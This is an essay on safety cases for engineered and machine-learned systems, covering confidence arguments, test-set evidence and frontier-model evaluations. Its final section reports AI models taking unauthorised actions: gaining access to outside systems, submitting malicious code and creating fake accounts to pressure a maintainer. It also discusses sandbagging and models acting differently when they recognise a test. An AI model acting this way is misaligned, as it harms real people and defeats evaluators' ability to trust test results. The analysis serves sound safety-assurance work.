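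Weak points are easier to see where the author has filled in the pattern, because an empty branch stands out. But authors do not have to write a confidence argument for every assertion. When an arrow has no assurance claim point, readers cannot tell whether the author judged the assertion trivial or never thought about it.

How separating the arguments affects review probably depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A reviewer can learn how a plant controls its hazards from the safety argument alone. But to decide whether to believe that argument, the reviewer has to go back and forth between it and the confidence argument, because a claim that a doubt has little effect on the safety argument can only be checked against the safety argument itself.

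In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon compares ways of expressing confidence. He calls argument structures of this kind, including the one he helped design, "far too bulky" to summarise confidence in a claim. They can still record the reasons for confidence well, but a manager deciding whether to release a system would need something shorter.

### Whether a justified step is enough

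McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), who work at DNV and draw on experience with industrial cases, argue in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* that a separate confidence argument is unnecessary. They describe a step in an argument as having premises, a conclusion and a justification, which explains why the step is valid in the circumstances. They hold that justified confidence in the premises and the justification automatically gives justified confidence in the conclusion. For the stress test, the justification would have to explain why a steady load is a suitable test for a component that vibrates in service.

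Engineers often turn work processes, project plans and analysis methods into claims. To reduce this clutter, McGeorge and Glomsrud also recommend keeping such material in documents designed for it and citing the results. Hawkins and colleagues had much the same complaint about undivided arguments. The two groups therefore agree on much of what the main argument should leave out, and disagree mainly about where the reasons for confidence should go.

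For a simple inference, McGeorge and Glomsrud have the better solution, since one sentence of justification is easier to read than a separate argument. Their reasoning works less well for evidence, because confidence in a premise needs a basis, and the lowest level of the argument contains only documents.

In their own example, they divide a system into components, each with a contract that states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The safety case cites the analysis of these contracts as evidence. They assume that competent experts have verified the analysis and that it can therefore be trusted. This is an asserted solution. A sceptical reader would want to know who the experts were, what they checked and what they might have missed. A short note may answer these questions, but if the answers are disputed, the safety case needs an argument.

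### Rushby's narrower version

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, agrees that claims about confidence should stay out of the main argument. He illustrates the difference with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. One section concerns whether the software's high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements for the whole system. Two of its objectives address this directly, one covering missing requirements and the other unnecessary ones. Five others do not, including one that the requirements be verifiable. A verifiable requirement can still be wrong, but reviewers are more likely to notice the error.

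However, Rushby accepts only one of the three places where Hawkins and colleagues attach confidence arguments.

| Assertion | Rushby's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted inference | Reject | The justification for the step already does this job |
| Asserted context | Reject | Context defines terms, and a definition cannot be right or wrong |
| Asserted solution | Accept | Claims about confidence can add to the support that the evidence gives |

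His view of inferences is largely persuasive. In the insulin pump example, the best reply to the doubt about low and high blood sugar is a new claim, supported by tests, that the measures against them do not interfere with each other. That claim is about the pump, so it belongs in the safety argument even under the 2011 rules.

Rushby's view of context holds for a definition of "adequately safe" but not for a hazard list, which can omit a hazard. An author who followed him would have to add the claim "the hazard list is complete" to the main argument and support it there. Readers could still see the doubt about completeness, but the safety argument would again contain a claim about a document.

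Rushby also objects to the recommendation that the safety argument focus on hazards, because there are other ways to argue for safety. None of his criticisms affects the case for defending an asserted solution separately.

### The cost of defending every citation

Large safety cases can have hundreds of elements. A published case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider has about 500. If 100 of them were citations of evidence, the 2011 pattern would require 900 claims, plus three more for each deficit listed.

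Hawkins and colleagues suggest giving priority to the assertions behind the largest reductions in risk. This makes the work manageable, but it ignores how doubtful the evidence is. For example, the test of an emergency brake may be both the most important item in a safety case and the easiest to defend, while an analysis made with an unfamiliar tool may support a smaller reduction in risk but need far more explanation.

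An author could begin by writing one sentence on the most serious doubt about each of the 100 citations. This might take a day or two, and it would show which citations need a full argument and record that someone had considered the others.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that money spent on a safety case is likely to come from another safety activity. If a confidence argument about missing vibration tests costs as much as a vibration test, the engineers should usually run the test instead.

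### The Nimrod review and the search for support

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost the Nimrod aircraft XV230 in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, concluded that preparing its safety case with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes him calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the key dangers, and he considered it essentially a paperwork exercise. He wanted safety cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

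A confidence argument can have the same fault. Its top claim is that sufficient confidence exists, and its author usually works for an organisation that wants approval for the system. It is easy to collect certificates and training records to support that claim. The pattern requires a list of doubts, but the same author may decide which to list and whether they matter. In the 2011 pump example, none of the three doubts leads anyone to change the pump or its documentation.

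Hawkins and colleagues cited the Nimrod review in support of separation because it had described many of the problems they found in undivided arguments. Hawkins later linked the practice of including material "just in case" to the lack of focus on risk that Haddon-Cave criticised in the review. Separation could help a reviewer notice that a thick document contains little about hazards. But it doesn't make the author look for hazards, and an organisation that treats one argument as paperwork will probably treat two the same way.

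### Starting from challenges

Hawkins now recommends a method that keeps the two arguments separate but changes when authors write a confidence argument. It has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the risk argument (the safety argument).
2. Look for significant challenges to that level.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to stage 1 for the next level.
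5. Have people outside the team review the safety case.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the safety case.

At stage 3, the author can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, write a confidence argument, write an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor it. The author therefore writes a confidence argument only where a challenge calls for one. Hawkins applies the method to a simplified insulin pump.

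| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Write a confidence argument about the document |
| Users may modify the pump | Rebut the challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Users may not follow the guide | Write an operational argument about training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Write a confidence argument about how engineers identified hazards, and set up a process for reporting new ones |
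| Experience with infusion pumps shows a risk of allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add the hazard to the log and the risk argument |

The method addresses two of the objections to separation. It takes less work, because assertions that nobody seriously challenges need no further argument. It also makes authors look for problems while they can still change the design. For example, if the evidence is a stress test under steady load, an engineer who raises the challenge about vibration early enough can add a vibration test.

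The search for challenges depends heavily on who raises them, and in stage 2 that is the developers. Hawkins adds independent review partly for this reason. His example shows how easily a search can miss something. The 2011 version of the pump included electric shock among its hazards, but the 2025 version doesn't, even after the search. The omission may only be a simplification, but a reader of the finished diagram couldn't tell.

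The confidence argument about the design document is also weak. Hawkins outlines claims about the qualifications of the engineers who wrote it, its review and the way the organisation manages its documents. None of these requires anyone to compare the document with a finished pump, although the challenge was that the two might differ. The outline also omits the 2011 pattern's claims about remaining deficits, so it contains only supporting claims. An author using the new method should keep the claims about deficits and check whether the evidence addresses the challenge that prompted the argument.

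Hawkins has so far illustrated the method only on this example. He plans to apply it to more complex systems and to have independent developers assess it.

### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber of the University of Victoria interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They sent 29 invitations through their professional networks. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine of them, the largest group, had prepared cases in the car industry. Two analysts independently labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic, then discussed their differences. Their agreement on the detailed labels rose from 57 to 97 per cent.

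The interviewer asked which methods the participants had used to assess or increase their confidence in a case.

| Method | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Peer or independent review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the reasoning | 5 |
| Considering the people who worked on the case | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Ratios, such as defeaters to claims | 3 |
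| Bayesian networks | 2 or fewer |
| Assurance 2.0 | 2 or fewer |

Only three of the 19 participants had written separate confidence arguments. Fifteen had used GSN or something similar, so unfamiliarity with such diagrams does not explain the low number. The true number could be higher, because the interviewer asked an open question and participants may have mentioned only what came to mind. Diemert and colleagues also warn that such a small sample, recruited from their own contacts, may not represent the profession.

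Thirteen participants viewed numerical methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively. Some did not know whether the methods worked. Others thought a number left out too much of the case, or that experts could not reliably turn their judgement into inputs. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86 per cent confident a system would not harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none, because engineers are used to trusting numbers.

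These are reasonable concerns, and Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples support some of them. But the concerns mostly come from people who had not seriously tried the methods. Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system. One liked it and had found that experts gave more useful assessments when they could react to an initial figure, even an arbitrary one. The other's opinion was unclear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes a middle position, using numbers for comparisons while accepting that they may not give a reliable absolute level of confidence.

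Participants also criticised the qualitative methods. One thought engineers relied too much on peer review, and others said it was unclear when to stop looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case. Yet the most striking benefit reported came from looking for defeaters. An organisation that had already written several safety cases did so and found about 25 new problems, roughly 12 of which were hard to fix. This supports searching for defeaters, which authors can do with or without a separate confidence argument.

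The most common barriers to any of these methods were extra work, mentioned by 13 participants, and inadequate guidance, mentioned by 12. Seventeen said assessing confidence had benefited their projects, but that figure covers every method, including ordinary review.

### Review by language models

Every participant relied on review and many worried about the workload, so automating some of the review is an obvious idea. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes using a large language model to review assurance cases written in GSN. Someone first converts each diagram into structured prose. The model's instructions include the review criteria and can also include an example case with a human's review of it. The test cases include a lane management system for cars, a pump that lets patients control their pain relief, and a highly automated vehicle.

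Two of the cases contained duplicate identifiers, which GSN does not allow. Software can detect such errors without a language model, but judging an asserted solution is harder. A model given only the converted diagram cannot detect that the laboratory tested the wrong part. At best, it could check whether that kind of test suits the claim. Given a written confidence argument, it could also look for missing doubts or weak replies, and given the test report as well, it could compare the argument with the report. Automated review would therefore make written reasons more useful, whether or not they are in a separate argument.

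### Whether safety cases work

The uncertainty about separation is part of a wider uncertainty about the value of safety cases. Habli and colleagues conclude that the empirical evidence for their value is weak, even though many practitioners like using safety cases. Hawkins, who helped develop the method, is one of the three authors. The main earlier investigation relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are hard to compare because the systems differ so much.

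Better evidence is difficult to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, accidents are rare, and managers do not want to pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues stress that weak evidence does not show that safety cases are useless. They want to know when a safety case is better than alternatives such as a detailed standard, and how it produces the benefit.

Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a clearer, more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but would reduce such events for software that taxis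 an unmanned aircraft. They admit that the study would be expensive and consider observing individual projects more practical.

Separation should be easier to test, because it makes predictions about readers rather than accidents. Researchers could adapt a design that Graydon proposed for a different question, in which volunteer safety experts are randomly divided into two groups that assess the same evidence by different methods. Here, one group could read a safety case with a single argument and the other a version with two, both containing planted faults such as a report on the wrong software version. Researchers could then measure how many faults each group found and how long it took.

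In a comparison of single and divided arguments, both versions would have to contain the same information. Writing a separate confidence argument makes an author think of doubts that might otherwise have gone unrecorded, so the divided version could do better simply because it contained more of them. That would be a reason to record doubts, but authors could record them in a single argument.

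## Evidence from tests of machine-learned components

The behaviour of a machine-learned component comes mostly from examples. To build one that recognises stop signs, engineers collect thousands of road images, people label the signs in them, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The engineers then run the finished program, called a model, on a separate set of labelled images, the test set. In a safety case, the evidence is usually the model's score on this set, such as its *recall*, the proportion of the signs it found.

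Citing this score is an asserted solution, just like citing a stress test. But nobody has written down exactly what a stop sign looks like, so reviewers cannot check the program against a detailed specification. The labelled data have to define the right behaviour as well as test for it. Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate about whether anyone can argue convincingly for the safety of complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection.

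### York's argument patterns

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a machine-learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern for the safety case author to fill in. The guidance mainly concerns models that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of safety evidence. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) places AMLAS inside a wider process for the whole autonomous system, which supplies the requirements the model must meet.

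In AMLAS, the claim that the model meets its safety requirements has two assurance claim points (ACPs), one for the model and one for the data. The ACP for the data leads to an argument about four properties. The examples in the table come from *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which works through the case of a stop-sign detector for a car in the UK.

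| Property | Meaning | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the conditions of use | All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads |
| Completeness | The data cover the expected variation | There are images of every workable combination of rain, fog, glare and so on |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something partly hides it |
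| Balance | There are enough examples of each kind | Each sign in the Highway Code appears equally often |

Both ACPs defend context elements. For the solution, which is the test results, Paterson and colleagues put the supporting claims in the main argument: the results show that the model meets the requirement, the test data are sufficient, and the test platform is close enough to the one in the car. This breaks the 2011 rule that the safety argument should contain only claims about the system, but it means that an author filling in the pattern cannot overlook the claim about test data. The pattern has no equivalent of the 2011 claims that the author has identified the doubts and that the remaining ones are acceptable. The nearest equivalent in AMLAS is a rule that authors justify any discrepancy between the data and the data requirements.

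### Whether the score is correct

A test score measures how often the model agrees with the labels, so the labels serve as the test oracle. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that detects eye disease. Three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on new labels. The same model's error rate was 30 per cent lower against the new labels.

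Wrong labels can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose people label 2,440 traffic cones and the model finds 2,334 of them, a recall of 95.7 per cent. If the labellers overlooked 60 cones half hidden behind barriers, and the model missed 50 of those, its true recall is 2,344 out of 2,500, or 93.8 per cent, and it missed 156 cones rather than 106. The model is likely to miss many of the same cones as the labellers, because a cone that is hard for a person to see in a photograph is often hard for the model too. AMLAS suggests having at least three people agree on each label, or having experts check a sample. Neither would help much if everyone looked at the same poor photograph, so a site plan showing where the cones stood would be a better check.

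*Leakage* occurs when information about the test data reaches the people or the algorithm developing the model. A camera might take 30 pictures a second, so if engineers divide the pictures randomly between training and testing, nearly every test picture will have an almost identical neighbour in the training set. The model can then score well even if it can't recognise anything new. Keeping all the pictures from each journey in the same set would avoid this.

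Leakage can also happen through repeated testing. Suppose developers train 50 models that would each find 95 per cent of cones in the long run, and test them all on the same 2,440 cones. If the models' errors are independent, the best one will score about 96 per cent by luck. AMLAS therefore requires three sets of data. Developers train models on the first and choose between them using the second, while a separate team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden until the developers consider the model ready. If the model fails on the verification data and the developers try again, they have learnt something about that data. A careful author would record every use of it and replace it after a few attempts.

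The report also has to identify the versions of the model, the images and the labels. In the stop-sign example, some of the images come from Germany, and someone has to remove those with signs not used in the UK. A score from before the removal is weak evidence of performance on the corrected set. The model may change as well. Paterson and colleagues describe a car whose computer needs a compressed model, which stores its internal numbers less precisely, so they repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

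These problems can concern either trustworthiness or appropriateness, depending on what the testers wrote. If there was leakage, the statement "The model found 95.7 per cent of cones in images it had never seen" is false, which is a problem of trustworthiness. The statement "The model found 95.7 per cent of the labelled cones in version 3 of the data" may be true but poor evidence, which is a problem of appropriateness.

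### Whether the score bears on safety

A test set can have correct labels and still differ from the conditions of use. According to AMLAS, 93.6 per cent of the patients in the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure were men. Suppose the cases in a test set had the same mix of men and women, and a model detected 96 per cent of cases in men but only 70 per cent in women. It would detect 94.3 per cent of all cases in the test set, but 83 per cent in a hospital where half the cases were women.

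Checking every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. AMLAS gives the example of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A test set with 2,440 signs would leave at least 14,416 combinations untested. The safety case author then has to explain why these gaps are tolerable, which is an argument about residual deficits.

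Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent cases that are realistic but difficult, such as partly hidden signs in fog. This is a good way to find faults, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in service. If a model finds 98 per cent of signs in clear weather and 80 per cent in fog, it scores 89 per cent on a set that is half fog. On roads where 5 per cent of signs appear in fog, it would find 97.1 per cent. To estimate a failure rate, testers must draw demands with the probabilities expected in service, as the shutdown software's testers did. An author who wants both kinds of evidence needs two test sets, or separate scores for each condition and a reliable estimate of how common each one is.

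The metric also has to reflect the hazard. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, conclude that overall accuracy is not a sufficient criterion for arguing that a driving function is safe. AMLAS gives a medical example, a model that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. Classing an urgent case as "observation" is worse than classing a semi-urgent one that way, so the developers counted each kind of error separately. The model called urgent cases routine 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times.

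The stop-sign example has three safety requirements: the detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues translate all three into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, so a model could reach 0.90 with very few false alarms and too many missed signs. Even a box that matches the sign perfectly in the image may not show how far away the sign is. Paterson and colleagues say that the author has to show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

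Even a detector that meets the requirement for 95 per cent of frames could miss some signs completely. Missing every sign in one frame out of 20 would be almost harmless, because the car sees each sign many times, but a detector that missed one sign in 20 in every frame would also meet the requirement, and the car would then drive through some junctions without stopping. AMLAS suggests compensating for errors in single frames by taking a majority vote over several. With nine frames and 80 per cent accuracy in each, the vote is right 98 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time if all nine frames go wrong together. The author should therefore report how many signs the detector missed completely.

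### Confidence arguments for a pedestrian detector

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) applies the 2011 method more directly to test results. Two of the six ACPs in its pattern concern the evidence from testing. ACP5 covers whether the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim, and ACP6 covers whether the measured performance is sufficient to support it. The table shows the claims under each ACP and the weaknesses Burton and colleagues found in ordinary test sets.

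| Claim | Weakness of an ordinary test set |
|---|---|
| ACP5: The test set can reveal dangerous faults | It gives an overall score, which can hide a systematic fault |
| ACP5: The test set represents the conditions of use | It probably shares the training data's biases and may lack rare, critical cases |
| ACP6: The score correlates with performance in use | The data may come from a different environment |
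| ACP6: The results extend to inputs nobody tested | The size and spread of the set limit what it can support |

These claims are a useful checklist for appropriateness, but none directly addresses wrong labels or leakage, so an author would still need the trustworthiness branch of the 2011 pattern.

Burton and colleagues tested the claims on a model that must detect partly hidden pedestrians. They covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 street images from Munich and measured activity inside the model. Some groups of its internal units had responded to the lower body in more than 80 per cent of cases, but responded in 25 per cent or fewer after it was covered. One group's response rate fell from 85 to 5 per cent. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on legs and feet, and Burton and colleagues conclude that the test set's ability to reveal faults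 needs to be reassessed.

The experiment provides limited counter-evidence, because units that respond to legs should stop responding when the legs are hidden, and the model may still recognise the person from the head and shoulders. In the example image, the model correctly detected a woman whose lower half had been covered. The measurements are more useful for deciding what to test next, such as pedestrians behind parked cars, than for estimating how often the model fails.

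### From 2,440 cones to an opinion

A large test set leaves little statistical doubt, even if the test set is poor. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate statistical doubt from doubt about the assumptions behind the statistics, and call the calculation that combines them "very much a research topic". Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) offer one way to combine the two in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their example is a traffic cone detector in a system that helps cars through roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106.

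They use subjective logic, which works with belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). If r observations favour the claim and s count against it, then:

b = r / (r + s + W) = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.9558

d = s / (r + s + W) = 106 / 2,442 = 0.0434

u = W / (r + s + W) = 2 / 2,442 = 0.0008

W is a fixed weight, normally 2 for a claim that is either true or false. Uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations. A larger W makes it fall more slowly as evidence accumulates.

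Each detected cone counts in favour, so 0.9558 is roughly the belief that the model will find the next cone. It is easy to misread this as confidence that the model meets a requirement. If every recall from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely beforehand, the same counts give about 93 per cent confidence that recall is at least 95 per cent, and almost none that it is at least 97 per cent. An author who attached 0.9558 to the claim that "recall is at least 97 per cent" would therefore greatly overstate the confidence in it.

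The uncertainty of 0.0008 is also misleading, because it depends only on the number of observations. It would be the same if every picture showed a clean cone in sunshine. If the data set contained ten copies of each picture, the uncertainty would fall to 0.00008, although the copies would add no information. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty to account for things such as limited knowledge of the data set's quality. They do not state how much they add or how they chose the amount.

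If an assessor keeps 80 per cent of the belief and disbelief and moves the rest to uncertainty, the opinion becomes 0.765 belief, 0.035 disbelief and 0.201 uncertainty. By the formula for u, an uncertainty of 0.201 corresponds to only about eight observations, so the correction makes 2,440 cones count as about eight. The size of the correction matters far more than the exact test score, so it needs its own justification. A confidence argument about labels, leakage and coverage could supply reasons, but turning them into a figure would still take judgement.

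### Updating confidence in service

Test data can also become outdated. AMLAS gives the example of models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. Their results depend heavily on whom a hospital admits to intensive care, which changes with demand. AMLAS therefore requires engineers to monitor the assumptions behind the evidence. For instance, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight can measure the light and hand control to the driver at dusk.

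Some changes require people to reconsider the safety requirements themselves. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, whose use revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This result would count as a success in a test that scored only the classification.

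Herd and Heinemann update the opinion while the car drives. They attach a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold, to the claim about the cone detector. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor computes a new opinion using the same formulas. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while three violations in ten frames give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

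The update has two steps. *Cumulative fusion* combines the old and new opinions, which amounts to adding up their observations. A *refuting challenge* then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Fusing the illustrative opinion, which has 0.765 belief, with the opinion from the second window gives 0.73 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty. If the challenge then moves a share of belief equal to the second window's disbelief, 0.25, the final opinion has 0.55 belief, 0.35 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty.

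The violations therefore count twice. Herd and Heinemann intend this, because they want confidence to drop immediately after a violation and recover gradually. As a result, readers cannot treat the number as an ordinary probability. Under the same assumption about the share of belief moved, one violation in every ten frames would eventually push belief towards zero. Recovery also becomes slower as evidence accumulates. If a bad window moved a quarter of the belief to disbelief after a year of good service, the car would need another good year to halve that disbelief. The number may work as an alarm, but it is less suitable as a long-term record of confidence.

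Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, belief fell and then slowly recovered. By the end of that run, uncertainty and belief were both lower than at the start. In a run without violations, belief rose. After a short run at night, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected little evidence. The method behaved as designed, but Herd and Heinemann did not test whether its numbers predict future failures.

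They acknowledge that engineers would have to tune the thresholds, and that the method assumes the windows are independent. Consecutive windows often show the same cones, so the method can count the same observation several times. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so confidence in the cone detector could rise while the car drives along an empty road. Leaving those frames out would solve this.

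A larger obstacle is that the simulator has the position of every cone, while a real car has no record of the cones it missed and needs indirect signs of error. AMLAS points out that pedestrians do not vanish, so if the detector loses someone it has already identified for a few frames, the system can assume the person is still there. A monitor could count such gaps, for cones as well as pedestrians. It would still miss any cone that the detector never picked up, so the operator would also need people to label a random sample of recordings from the road.

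## Evidence in safety cases for frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their tasks are too varied for people to list the right answers in advance, as people can when they label stop signs. Several early safety cases for these models therefore use an *inability argument*, which is that the model cannot cause a certain kind of harm, whatever its users' goals or its own. The alternatives are to argue that other measures keep a dangerous model under control, or that the model can do harm but reliably won't.

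The evidence for an inability argument is usually an evaluation, a set of tasks that require the dangerous ability. Suppose a developer gives a model 40 hacking tasks in a simulated network, and the model solves none. The goal in the safety case is "The model cannot help people carry out serious cyberattacks", and the solution is the evaluation report. The asserted solution is the claim that failing these 40 tasks is good enough evidence for the goal.

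In an inability argument, the developer wants the model to fail the test, so a broken task or a missing tool makes the model look safer. A badly run test usually has the opposite effect. The shutdown software, for example, would have looked worse than it was if its test computer had kept crashing.

### How much a failure counts

Suppose an assessor initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. A model that has the ability and tries its best has a 5 per cent chance of failing all 40 tasks, and a model without it always fails them all. There may also be some chance that the test completely fails to reveal the ability, because of a fault or because the model doesn't try. The table shows how likely the model is to have the ability after it fails every task. The last column assumes a test so large that no capable model could fail it by bad luck.

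| Chance that the test hides the ability | Chance of ability after 40 failures | Chance of ability after a very large test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 per cent | Almost 0 |
| 10 per cent | 12.7 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 25.1 per cent | 23.1 per cent |

Adding tasks only removes the effect of luck, so the author would do better to focus on the reasons an ability might stay hidden, which the confidence argument should address.

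### Faults in the test

The most basic reason to doubt a failed evaluation is that the task may have been impossible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that it had misconfigured some cyber evaluation tasks, leaving them without an apparent solution, Cyber Daily reported. AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive approaches. Failing such a task is not evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested, since a capable model would fail too. Testers can guard against this by having a person solve every task beforehand.

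A description of the test can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Because the model could look up help that it should not have had, the results may overstate its hacking ability, which is an error on the safe side. But the results are unusable for a claim about how the model behaves in a closed simulation.

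Anthropic's first search for these faults was incomplete. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some reason to trust the second search. But a Claude model reviewing Claude transcripts may overlook the same things each time, so an author citing the search under CC12 (the claim that the author has identified the deficits) should have people check a sample.

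Weak prompts and tools are harder to detect than a wrong connection. A model may fail because the testers wrote poor instructions or gave it no way to run its own code. An author can record how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it could use and how long the testers spent trying to improve its score. A second team can then try to get a higher score. If they fail, readers have some idea of the effort an attacker might need, but no proof that the model lacks the ability.

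Even a flawless evaluation may not be appropriate evidence for a claim about the released model. Users may connect the model to better tools or train it further on their own data, and later versions may be more capable. The author therefore has to state which model, tools and period the claim covers.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a steel component, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it recognises an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*, even an accurate record of its failures is poor evidence of what it can do. Tests of behaviour can also mislead if the model behaves better in tests than in use, even if it hides no ability.

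An incident in July 2026 shows how difficult evidence from evaluations is to interpret. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI later replayed the situation in simulations, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

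The improvement could come from better training, the model recognising the test, or both. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account of AISI's investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

The difference can be large. Suppose an older model attacks in 20 per cent of runs and a newer one in 5 per cent, a fourfold improvement. Suppose the older model recognises the test in 10 per cent of runs and the newer one in 60 per cent, and that neither attacks when it recognises the test. In the remaining runs, the older model attacks about 22 per cent of the time and the newer one 12.5 per cent, an improvement of less than a factor of two.

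Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and attacked. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Believing that a situation is a test can therefore accompany worse behaviour as well as better, so an author can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer.

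Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the model may give the same bad justification when real people are involved. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, because the safety case needs a claim about how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise one. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't enough to show how often it recognised one, because it could do so without mentioning it.

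### A large claim and its evidence

In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring for novel attacks after release.

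In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the template for resting the claim about novel attacks on evidence instead of argument. This can't be a fault in itself, because every safety case has claims that rest directly on evidence. But a monitoring procedure might be good evidence that somebody would notice certain attacks, and "no risk" is a much stronger claim. If a single arrow connects the two, its confidence argument would have to contain most of the safety argument.

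An expanded version of the claim already existed. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues used the template to try out Assurance 2.0. In one part of their hypothetical argument, the developer can detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
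- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The steps take seven days in total only if there is no delay between them, so Barrett and colleagues make that a separate claim. Their evidence that the developer could take the model offline is a successful test of the emergency procedure, to which they attach the defeater that people might not follow the procedure under pressure. Withdrawing a popular product could cost the company far more than a drill does.

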